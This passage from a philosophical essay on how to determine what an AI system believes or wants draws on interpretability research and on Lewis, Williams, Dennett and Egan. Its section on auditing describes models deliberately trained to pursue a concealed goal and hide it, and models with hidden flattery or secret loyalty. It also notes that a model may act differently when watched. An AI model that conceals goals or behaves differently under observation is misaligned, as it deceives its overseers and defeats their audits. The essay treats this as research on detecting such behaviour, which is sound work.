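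A similar edit suggests that inserting a coherent set of states is difficult. Opus 4.6 was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers changed its plan to "mouse". This worked about half the time, but some of the new lines made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

### Auditing a planted motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues created a model with a concealed goal so that auditors could practice finding it. They started with Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The preferences included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. They intended its goal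 to be doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an AI auditor. With a verbalizer but no access to the training data, the auditor found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 percent of its attempts, according to Anthropic. Without a verbalizer, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even when it had other tools for reading activations. Success also depended on which layer the activations came from. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

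An audit counted as a success if it established that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. This knowledge doesn't establish a motive, because a model that wants to please reward models would have it, but so would a model that has 47 separate habits and has read where they come from. The five preferences left out of the second stage of training could help to distinguish these two cases. A model that has only learned habits has no reason to show those five, but a model should show them if it wants high scores and believes the study. The auditors could describe what they found as a motive because Marks and colleagues had designed the training to produce one.

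Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor that could only converse with the models identified the behavior 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many different passages for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent without using activations. Tools that read or changed activations did worse overall. They helped most with a group of models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, raising the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

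This pattern may arise because a model that has read descriptions of its own behavior probably has states connected with those descriptions, which a tool that works in words may find. A model that has only practiced the behavior may have no such states. Other explanations are possible, since the models trained on documents were also more likely to confess when questioned.

These methods all extend labels from states that researchers can check to states that they can't, so they assume that a network codes a concealed goal in much the same way as one it openly states. The secret-word experiments support this assumption. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. It reused verbalizers on lightly retrained copies of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The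 sadistic Qwen is evidence against the assumption. In nearly all the supporting experiments, researchers had planted the secret themselves, usually with a small amount of extra training. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a production model won't come with a planted answer. Nobody knows whether a network would code a goal in the same way as a planted one if the goal arose during ordinary training and the model had some reason to hide it.

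Dennett's fourth condition makes such a goal even harder to recognize. Under it, the scientist should distrust a translation that conflicts too much with what the subject openly says and does. Most of Sam's life is consistent with his secretly thinking the paintings are poor. But if an auditor's tool indicated an alien goal in a model that had always been helpful, the auditor would have to decide whether the model was unusual or the tool was wrong.

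### Truth or common opinion

Labels can be doubtful even without concealment. If every true statement in a probe's training data is also widely believed, a probe for truth and a probe for common opinion will be equally accurate. Friedman and Duede suggest several properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, including reasonableness, folk knowledge and what experts widely believe.

Researchers can rule out some rival interpretations of a probe by choosing better examples. Many people believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, which is false, so a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief should disagree about it. Expert opinion is harder to separate from truth, because researchers usually get their true/false labels from experts. One way around this is to use arithmetic, since a calculator can label sums that no expert has thought about.

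Friedman and Duede are more worried that a state passing the usual tests for belief may only be an acceptance. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting something means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing for the trial without believing it. Acceptance depends on the situation and what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations. The tests may not separate the two because both guide behavior, can occur in many subjects, and have to be fairly coherent.

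Suppose a bakery uses a language model to plan its orders, and a probe finds a state that seems to be the belief that flour will arrive on Friday. The staff could change one thing at a time.

| Change | If the model believes it | If the model only accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's van breaks down | The state should weaken | The state may stay, because the plan still assumes a delivery |
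| A late delivery would now ruin a wedding | The state should stay the same | The state may weaken |
| Someone asks, outside the planning, whether flour will come | The state should stay the same | The state may disappear |

A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements would have no examples of this difference to learn from. Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start with the model's behavior under varied conditions. They suggest changing its training, its standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access.

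In one example from neuroscience, researchers learned what to look for inside an animal by observing its behavior. Weakly electric fish navigate in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers studied how the fish responded to signals applied across the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such broad signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

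This is good advice, and it is compatible with interventions, which Friedman and Duede don't reject. The rows of the bakery table are themselves interventions on the model's situation, and researchers can read the state after each one. Gilg and colleagues similarly kept the tasks the same, changed the character and found that the probe's score changed sign. Researchers could go further and copy the bakery state from the planning conversation into the other one. If the previously doubtful model then told the person asking that flour would come, the state would have an effect outside the plan. That would be some evidence that the model's normal doubt came from the state's absence in that conversation, as the acceptance account predicts.

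Observing only behavior, even across varied situations, also fails in Dennett's original case. Sam praises the paintings to buyers, colleagues and his son, and would praise them to any researcher who asked. Friedman and Duede concede that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. Neither more situations nor better examples can distinguish truth from another property that holds in exactly the same cases. If Asa is Beth's neighbor on the right, a probe that detects whether "Asa snores" is true also detects whether Beth has a snoring neighbor on her right.

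## What could select one of the remaining interpretations

When two interpretations agree on every test an interpreter could run, only a principle about what makes an interpretation correct can decide between them. For example, an engineer can trace and alter every number in the lever robot that calculates its scores, but at least five interpretations will still fit besides the usual one, that the robot wants clean rooms.

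| Interpretation | What it claims about the robot |
|---|---|
| Reversed | It hates clean rooms and always picks the option it likes least |
| Exchanged | The 0.9 is how much it values the result of L, and the 1 is how confident it is of getting that result |
| Loft | It wants a clean room under a filthy loft, and takes for granted that the loft is filthy |
| Shifted | Its state for the bedroom stands for the kitchen, and what its state for "clean" applies to changes to compensate |
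| Sensor | It wants its dirt sensor to read zero, which has so far happened exactly when the floor was clean |

### Contents that mark real similarities

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities, and that this helps fix what people think. Green is more natural than grue, the property of being green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, because green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it gives people thoughts about natural properties.

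Naturalness comes in degrees. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) treated properties such as mass and charge as the most natural and ranked the others by how long a chain of definitions connects them to these. Cats and puddles need long chains, but a random assortment of objects would need a far longer one. The interpreter weighs naturalness against everything else that makes an interpretation fit, so people can still think about grue things if they have some reason to.

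Lewis applied this to a puzzle Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Quaddition is like addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some limit. If a student has never worked with numbers above the limit, her answers fit both, and an interpreter could read any instruction in her brain as an instruction to quadd. Quadding is less natural because its definition needs an extra "or", so Lewis held that she intends to add by default. She could still intend to quadd, for example to tease philosophers, but then something she said or thought would fit addition badly.

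The same reasoning counts against the shifted interpretation of the robot, which needs a longer definition of what "clean" applies to. An interpreter could hide the length by inventing a short word, as Williams did with "fruns", but naturalness doesn't depend on the interpreter's vocabulary. The reasoning also counts a little against the loft interpretation, which adds a condition that the usual one lacks. It doesn't affect the reversed interpretation, because hating clean rooms involves the same property as wanting them. It may favor the sensor interpretation, because a voltage of zero in a wire is closer to the vocabulary of physics than a clean floor is, since what counts as clean depends partly on what people mind.

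Lewis took naturalness to be part of what makes something the content of a thought. He wasn't reporting a discovery about what people tend to think about, so nobody could confirm his claim by examining brains. He also expected naturalness to leave some indeterminacy, and remarked that undetached rabbit-parts seem hardly less natural than rabbits.

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that Lewis thought naturalness fixes what words refer to. In Lewis's theory of language, conventions govern whole sentences. English speakers try to say "It's raining" only when it is raining, but they have no separate convention about "London". Lewis therefore didn't mind if several assignments of referents to words gave every sentence the right truth conditions. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis was arguing on Putnam's terms, and he said it would be better to start with thoughts and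 then move on to language.

Schwarz accepts that naturalness had a role in Lewis's account of thought, but thinks the role was small and dispensable. Suppose an interpreter attributes to someone who orders mushroom soup a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Charity probably excludes this desire without help from naturalness, because it is so unlike anything people want. Naturalness also can't exclude a desire for a saucer of mud, which is about as natural as a saucer of soup. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, instead treats Lewis's reply to Putnam as his most detailed response to the problem of how thoughts get their content, and Weatherson defends a position between the two.

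Lewis assigned contents to whole brain states and didn't assume that the brain contains anything like words. If Schwarz is right, Lewis's theory offers no direct rule for labeling a single state inside a network, which is what researchers who use probes want to do.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, tries to explain why naturalness should matter by appealing to simplicity. On this account, the correct theory of a language is the simplest one that fits how people use it. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. With a predicate F that means "is in a world where the laws of physics are such-and-such", a physicist could state all those laws as "Something is F". Lewis ruled this out by measuring simplicity in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties. By that measure, a permuted theory is a little more complicated than the ordinary one, so the preference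 for simple theories already favors natural referents without a separate rule.

A decade later, Williams (2021) argued instead, in *Reply to Critics*, that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a thinker most responsive to reasons. People generalize from what they have seen, and unnatural properties make bad explanations. If Sally sees several red balls turn upward and concludes that all red balls do, she is reasoning well, but she would be reasoning badly if her word "red" stood for some unnatural property. Dickie objected that redness might not explain the movement either, since a demon might be hitting the balls with a tennis racquet on a whim, yet Sally would still be thinking about red. Williams replied that her explanation would be false but still good, given what she has seen.

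This seems a better basis than simply preferring short definitions, but it applies only to systems that form explanations. The lever robot multiplies two numbers and compares the results. Unless it also generalizes from one room to another, no interpretation makes it better or worse at explaining anything.

### What training selected

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, since animals have hearts today because of what pumping did for their ancestors. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander use functions of this kind to explain what brain states represent. For a network, training takes the place of natural selection, since it keeps the changes to the weights that improve the network's score.

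*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), a summary of Williams's book of the same name, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as the room warms, and the thermostat works properly only if particular temperatures cause particular bends. Each bend therefore represents the temperature that is supposed to cause it.

Suppose the lever robot's trainers rewarded clean floors. On the reversed interpretation, the robot desires dirt, and this desire survived training only because the robot never satisfied it, which is a very odd function for a desire. The exchanged interpretation also fails if training adjusted the 0.9 until it matched how often L left the bedroom clean, because the number's function is then to track that frequency. The shifted interpretation fails because conditions in the bedroom, not the kitchen, affected the state it assigns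 to the kitchen. Nothing in training depended on the loft, so the robot has no function concerning it, and no reason remains to attribute to the robot any desire about lofts.

The sensor interpretation is much harder to rule out. Philosophers usually illustrate this difficulty with frogs, which snap at flies. Each time a snap fed one of a frog's ancestors, the target was a fly, food, and a small, dark, moving thing. Millikan's approach favors food, because the rest of the frog needs food from a successful snap. Neander's favors small, dark, moving things, because the frog's visual system can respond to them. Millikan and Neander accept the same history but disagree about which part of it determines the content.

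If 800 of 1,000 training runs end with a clean floor, a zero from the sensor and a reward, a robot aiming at any one of these three would have succeeded in the same 800 runs. The trainers could add 50 runs with tape over the sensor, so that it reads zero above a dirty floor, and inspect the floor before giving a reward. A robot could then get a zero reading without getting a reward, so the training history would be better evidence that the robot aims at clean floors than that it aims at zero readings.

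The robot's training history would not favor interpreting its state as about clean floors rather than about the reward, because every success at getting the reward was also rewarded. Someone who thinks a state's function determines what it is about can answer that nothing inside the robot ever detected the reward, so training can't have selected a state for responding to it. This reply is fair for a simple robot but weaker for a language model trained on text about how developers train language models.

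The engineer may not learn what she wants to know even from a history that separates two goals. A state's function is what it is supposed to do. The 50 runs might make clean floors the function of the robot's goal state while changing its weights so little that the robot still tries to get a zero reading. According to the theory, the robot would then be malfunctioning, and someone trying to predict its next move would do better to ignore the goal state's function.

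Williams uses functions only for perception and the control of movement. He thinks the simple account fails for beliefs and desires because beliefs can be false and desires unsatisfied even when nothing is malfunctioning. For example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls. Harry wants world peace but doesn't get it, because his influence is limited. Theorists such as Millikan hope that a more sophisticated account of functions will cover these cases.

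In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers suggests a more direct way for thoughts to get their content from perception. Suppose a function determines that a perceptual state represents two things as one meter apart, and a person's thoughts use that state or another that inherits its content. She can then think about something 200 meters away by chaining 200 such distances, even if she can see only 100 meters. Her thoughts are then about real distances beyond her bubble, which mostly solves the bubble puzzle.

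Researchers with access to activations can check whether a system uses the same code in both places. If the robot did have a state about the loft, and this state contained the code the robot produces when it sees clean floors, an interpreter could no longer claim that the state meant a filthy loft. But a network might reuse a pattern of activation for an unrelated purpose, so the researchers would also have to show that later parts of the network respond to the pattern in the same way in both cases.

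All this assumes that a system's past can fix what its present states represent. Williams accepts the consequence that a physical copy of Sally who came into existence by chance would have perceptions without content. On the same assumption, two networks with the same weights could represent different things if they had learned those weights in different environments.

### Rational steps between perception and action

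Under Lewis's principles, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his movements. Williams also applies rationality to the internal states between perception and action. He holds that the correct interpretation of these states is the one that makes the agent most rational, so that its evidence justifies its beliefs, and its beliefs and desires justify its actions.

The reversed robot always acts against its own desires, so this standard rejects it. But the standard provides no new evidence that the robot is rational. It is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an interpreter has to supply. If a robot really did hate clean rooms and choose badly, an interpreter who followed this standard would conclude the opposite. Williams would reply that no further fact could make it true that the robot hated clean rooms and chose badly.

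Looking at the steps inside the robot helps more with the exchanged interpretation. If new observations change the 0.9 and not the 1, Armstrong's assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs already favors the usual labels, and the standard of rationality gives another reason to prefer them. On the exchanged interpretation, a few failures to clean the bedroom would make the robot care less about a result because it didn't happen. People sometimes do that, but failing to get something is rarely a good reason to stop wanting it. The standard can't be applied to a robot that never updates either number.

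Williams originally required a separate inner state for each belief. Adam Pautz objected that a creature running on a connectionist network, which needn't contain such separate states, could share all of Sally's conscious experiences and actions, and that it would still have her beliefs. Williams conceded that he needed a weaker requirement for at least some such creatures, but he still denied that a giant lookup table would have her beliefs, whatever it did or felt. A language model probably falls between these cases, so how weak the requirement should be matters to anyone looking for beliefs in one.

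Interpreters also use charity to assess what an agent wants, apart from how well its attitudes fit together. Lewis proposed in 1974 that Karl and his interpreters share a basic way of learning from evidence and a basic set of values. Their different experiences would then explain most differences in what they believe and want. He knew this was only roughly true, because training can change basic values too, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel. Since common sense can't predict such effects in detail, Lewis set them aside and recommended not applying the principle too strictly.

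This gap is serious for a neural network, because training produced whatever values the network has rather than adjusting values it already shared with people. Charity would exclude the loft interpretation, since nobody sensible has a basic desire for a filthy loft. But this assumes that the robot's basic desires resemble ours, and an interpreter is often trying to find out whether a system's desires do.

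Chalmers gives another reason to distrust charity about desires. We can easily imagine an entirely amoral person, and we could interpret one if we met them. Someone who never learns from experience is only slightly harder to imagine. An agent who rejects the simplest deductions, or who systematically acts against its own goals, is much harder to make sense of. Chalmers concludes that deduction and fitting means to ends matter far more to interpretation than morality or learning from experience, and he doubts that morality or learning from experience fixes content at all. On his view, an interpreter can still reject the reversed robot, but isn't generally entitled to assume that a system's goals are decent or ordinary.

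Even the assumption that an agent fits means to ends may help an interpreter less than it seems to. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that interpretationists who rely on decision theory's existing representation theorems have three options, and that radical interpretation is impossible under all of them. Williams says that interpreting an alien psychology would require an account of what is rational for that kind of mind, which nobody has yet.

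### Just more theory

Hilary Putnam's argument, if it worked, would defeat all of these constraints at once. In Lewis's reconstruction, the correct interpretation of a language is whichever one makes its speakers' total theory true. But any consistent theory is true on countless interpretations, provided the world contains enough things. An ideal theory could then hardly be false, whatever the world was like. *Lewis on magnetism* emphasizes that Putnam's paradox is therefore about which sentences are true, not just what words refer to.

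Putnam argues that adding the sentence "a word must refer to whatever causes people to use it" doesn't settle what words refer to. The sentence is just more theory, and we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. Similarly, an engineer might write that the robot's bedroom state stands for whatever training selected it to respond to. On a permuted interpretation of English, "selected" and "respond to" apply to different things, and her sentence is true even if the state stands for the kitchen.

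Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. An interpretation must assign words to things that cause their use, not just make the sentence about causes true. Similarly, reinterpreting a sign that forbids dogs so that it forbids cats wouldn't let dogs through a locked gate.

Lewis thought people still find Putnam's argument convincing partly because the skeptic has a winning strategy in debate. Whatever constraint the other side describes, the skeptic can ask what gives the words of the description their meaning, and answering with the same constraint begs the question. But in his view the description may still be correct, and its words may have their meanings because of the very constraint they describe.

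The other reason is the idea that people decide how their own words refer. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were so, any constraint would exist only because people had adopted it by saying or thinking something, which would itself need interpreting. Lewis concluded that people don't decide how their words refer, and that what they say and think doesn't even settle what determines reference.

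I think this answers the objection, especially for someone studying a machine.

 

The engineer can hold the meanings of her own words fixed while she asks what the robot's states stand for, and a skeptic who won't let her do that is no longer asking about the robot in particular. But Lewis's reply shows only that a constraint could select an interpretation by being in force, not which constraint is in force. Different constraints can favor different interpretations. If naturalness favors a zero voltage and the training history favors clean floors, the reply doesn't help her choose between them.

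### Is a constraint still missing?

In 1974 Lewis was sure that a proof that two perfect interpretations could conflict would only show that a constraint was missing. Nine years later he gave such a proof for the constraints of fit. He showed that exchanging equivalent worlds produces a conflicting interpretation that fits just as well, and he concluded that interpretation also needs charity with a built-in preference for natural contents.

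He was so confident because he thought it beyond serious doubt that human language has a fairly determinate interpretation, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. That is reasonable for people, who seem to know roughly what they mean by "cat". Nobody has the same assurance about the lever robot. If two accounts of what it wants fit every constraint we know of, we may be missing a constraint, or the robot may be too simple for there to be a fact about which account is right. A language model is far more complex and produces fluent English statements about what it wants, but whether those statements give us the same assurance about its goals depends on how we interpret them.

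### Living with some indeterminacy

Dennett accepts that two interpretations could in principle be equally good, and that no deeper fact would then decide between them. He thinks this will almost never happen, for the same reason that cryptographers can be almost certain a solution is the only one if it makes sense throughout a long message. A very short message may have several sensible solutions.

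A code that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so picking out the right one takes about 88 bits of information. English is so repetitive that each letter of the message provides roughly 3.2 bits for ruling out wrong keys. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28, so a message of around thirty letters usually has only one solution. An interpreter of a large network has far more evidence than a message of that length provides.

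But wrong keys fail because they turn the message into gibberish, and rivals produced by relabeling don't do that. Suppose a coded record of coin tosses uses X for one side and Y for the other. No matter how long the record is, it won't reveal which letter means heads. The reversed and shifted interpretations are similar, because we construct them so that they must fit new evidence as well as the originals do. Dennett's argument works against them only if some of the joint constraints distinguish them from the originals, as a training history or a link to perception might.

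Dennett would probably ask what difference the remaining rival interpretations make. In *Get Real* (1994), he imagines advising the engineers of a humanoid robot called Cog. They would care that it lacked real, "intrinsic" meaning only if a robot without it would blunder about or destroy itself. This attitude is sensible toward a robot that already works, but it is less reassuring if the engineers plan to improve the robot's decisions, because whether making it pick the lowest score would fix the robot or break it depends on whether the reversed interpretation is true.

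Frances Egan traces the problem to what people expect content to do. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she points out that mappings are easy to find. A device adds if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that its transitions correspond to sums, but assigning contents this way doesn't yet explain anything about minds. She distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. In a model of how people reach for objects, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port could do the same subtraction to plot a course. The mathematical description is the same for both and doesn't mention hands or treasure.

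On Egan's view, cognitive content, such as "the position of the hand", is a gloss that researchers add to connect the calculation with the ability they are trying to explain. A different question may call for a different gloss. Someone studying a frog's vision might describe a state as representing a small, dark, moving thing, while someone studying how frogs feed might prefer "fly". Neither needs to be the state's one true content. Davidson made a similar concession about reference with his comparison to temperature scales, but Egan's applies to what a whole state represents.

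The mathematical description of the lever robot is that it multiplies two numbers and picks the larger product. Its owner can add the gloss that it wants clean floors, and a technician checking the wiring can add that it keeps the sensor at zero. Both glosses work well as long as the sensor reading matches the state of the floor. When it doesn't, they suggest different behavior, and the choice between them no longer depends only on what someone wants explained. Egan also notes that theories like the model of reaching assume from the start that people succeed at the task. Everyone knows what success is when a person reaches for a cup, but an interpreter can't take that for granted when a system's goal is in dispute.

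*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses this difficulty to challenge thought logging, the running list of an AI's attitudes that Chalmers hopes for. If several conflicting sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint, there may be no single list to recover, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to fix one set of attitudes.

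Giving up interpretationism doesn't automatically help, because a theory based on functions still needs a way to choose between the fly and the small, dark, moving thing. Strict constraints also have a drawback, since a log built on the assumption of ideal rationality would leave out the mistakes and conflicts that its readers might most want to see. A log could instead record only what all the surviving interpretations share, which is one of the policies Lewis considered for Karl. For the lever robot, that would be little more than how far L is ahead of R and that the robot is going to pull L.

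The last table applies the constraints to the robot, assuming that its trainers rewarded clean floors.

| Rival | Naturalness | Function from training | Rationality and charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | No effect | Removes it, because the goal state survived by producing clean floors | Removes it by assuming that the robot doesn't act against its own desires |
| Exchanged | No effect | Removes it if training fitted the 0.9 to how often L cleans | Removes it if new evidence changes the 0.9 and not the 1 |
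| Loft | Counts slightly against it, because it adds a condition | Removes it, because nothing in training depended on the loft | Removes it only by assuming that the robot's basic desires are like ours |
| Shifted | Counts against it, because its contents take longer to define | Removes it, because the bedroom affected the state and the kitchen didn't | Removes it only if the robot generalizes from what it observes |
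| Sensor | May favor it | Removes it only if training separated clean floors from zero readings | No effect while the floor and the sensor agree |
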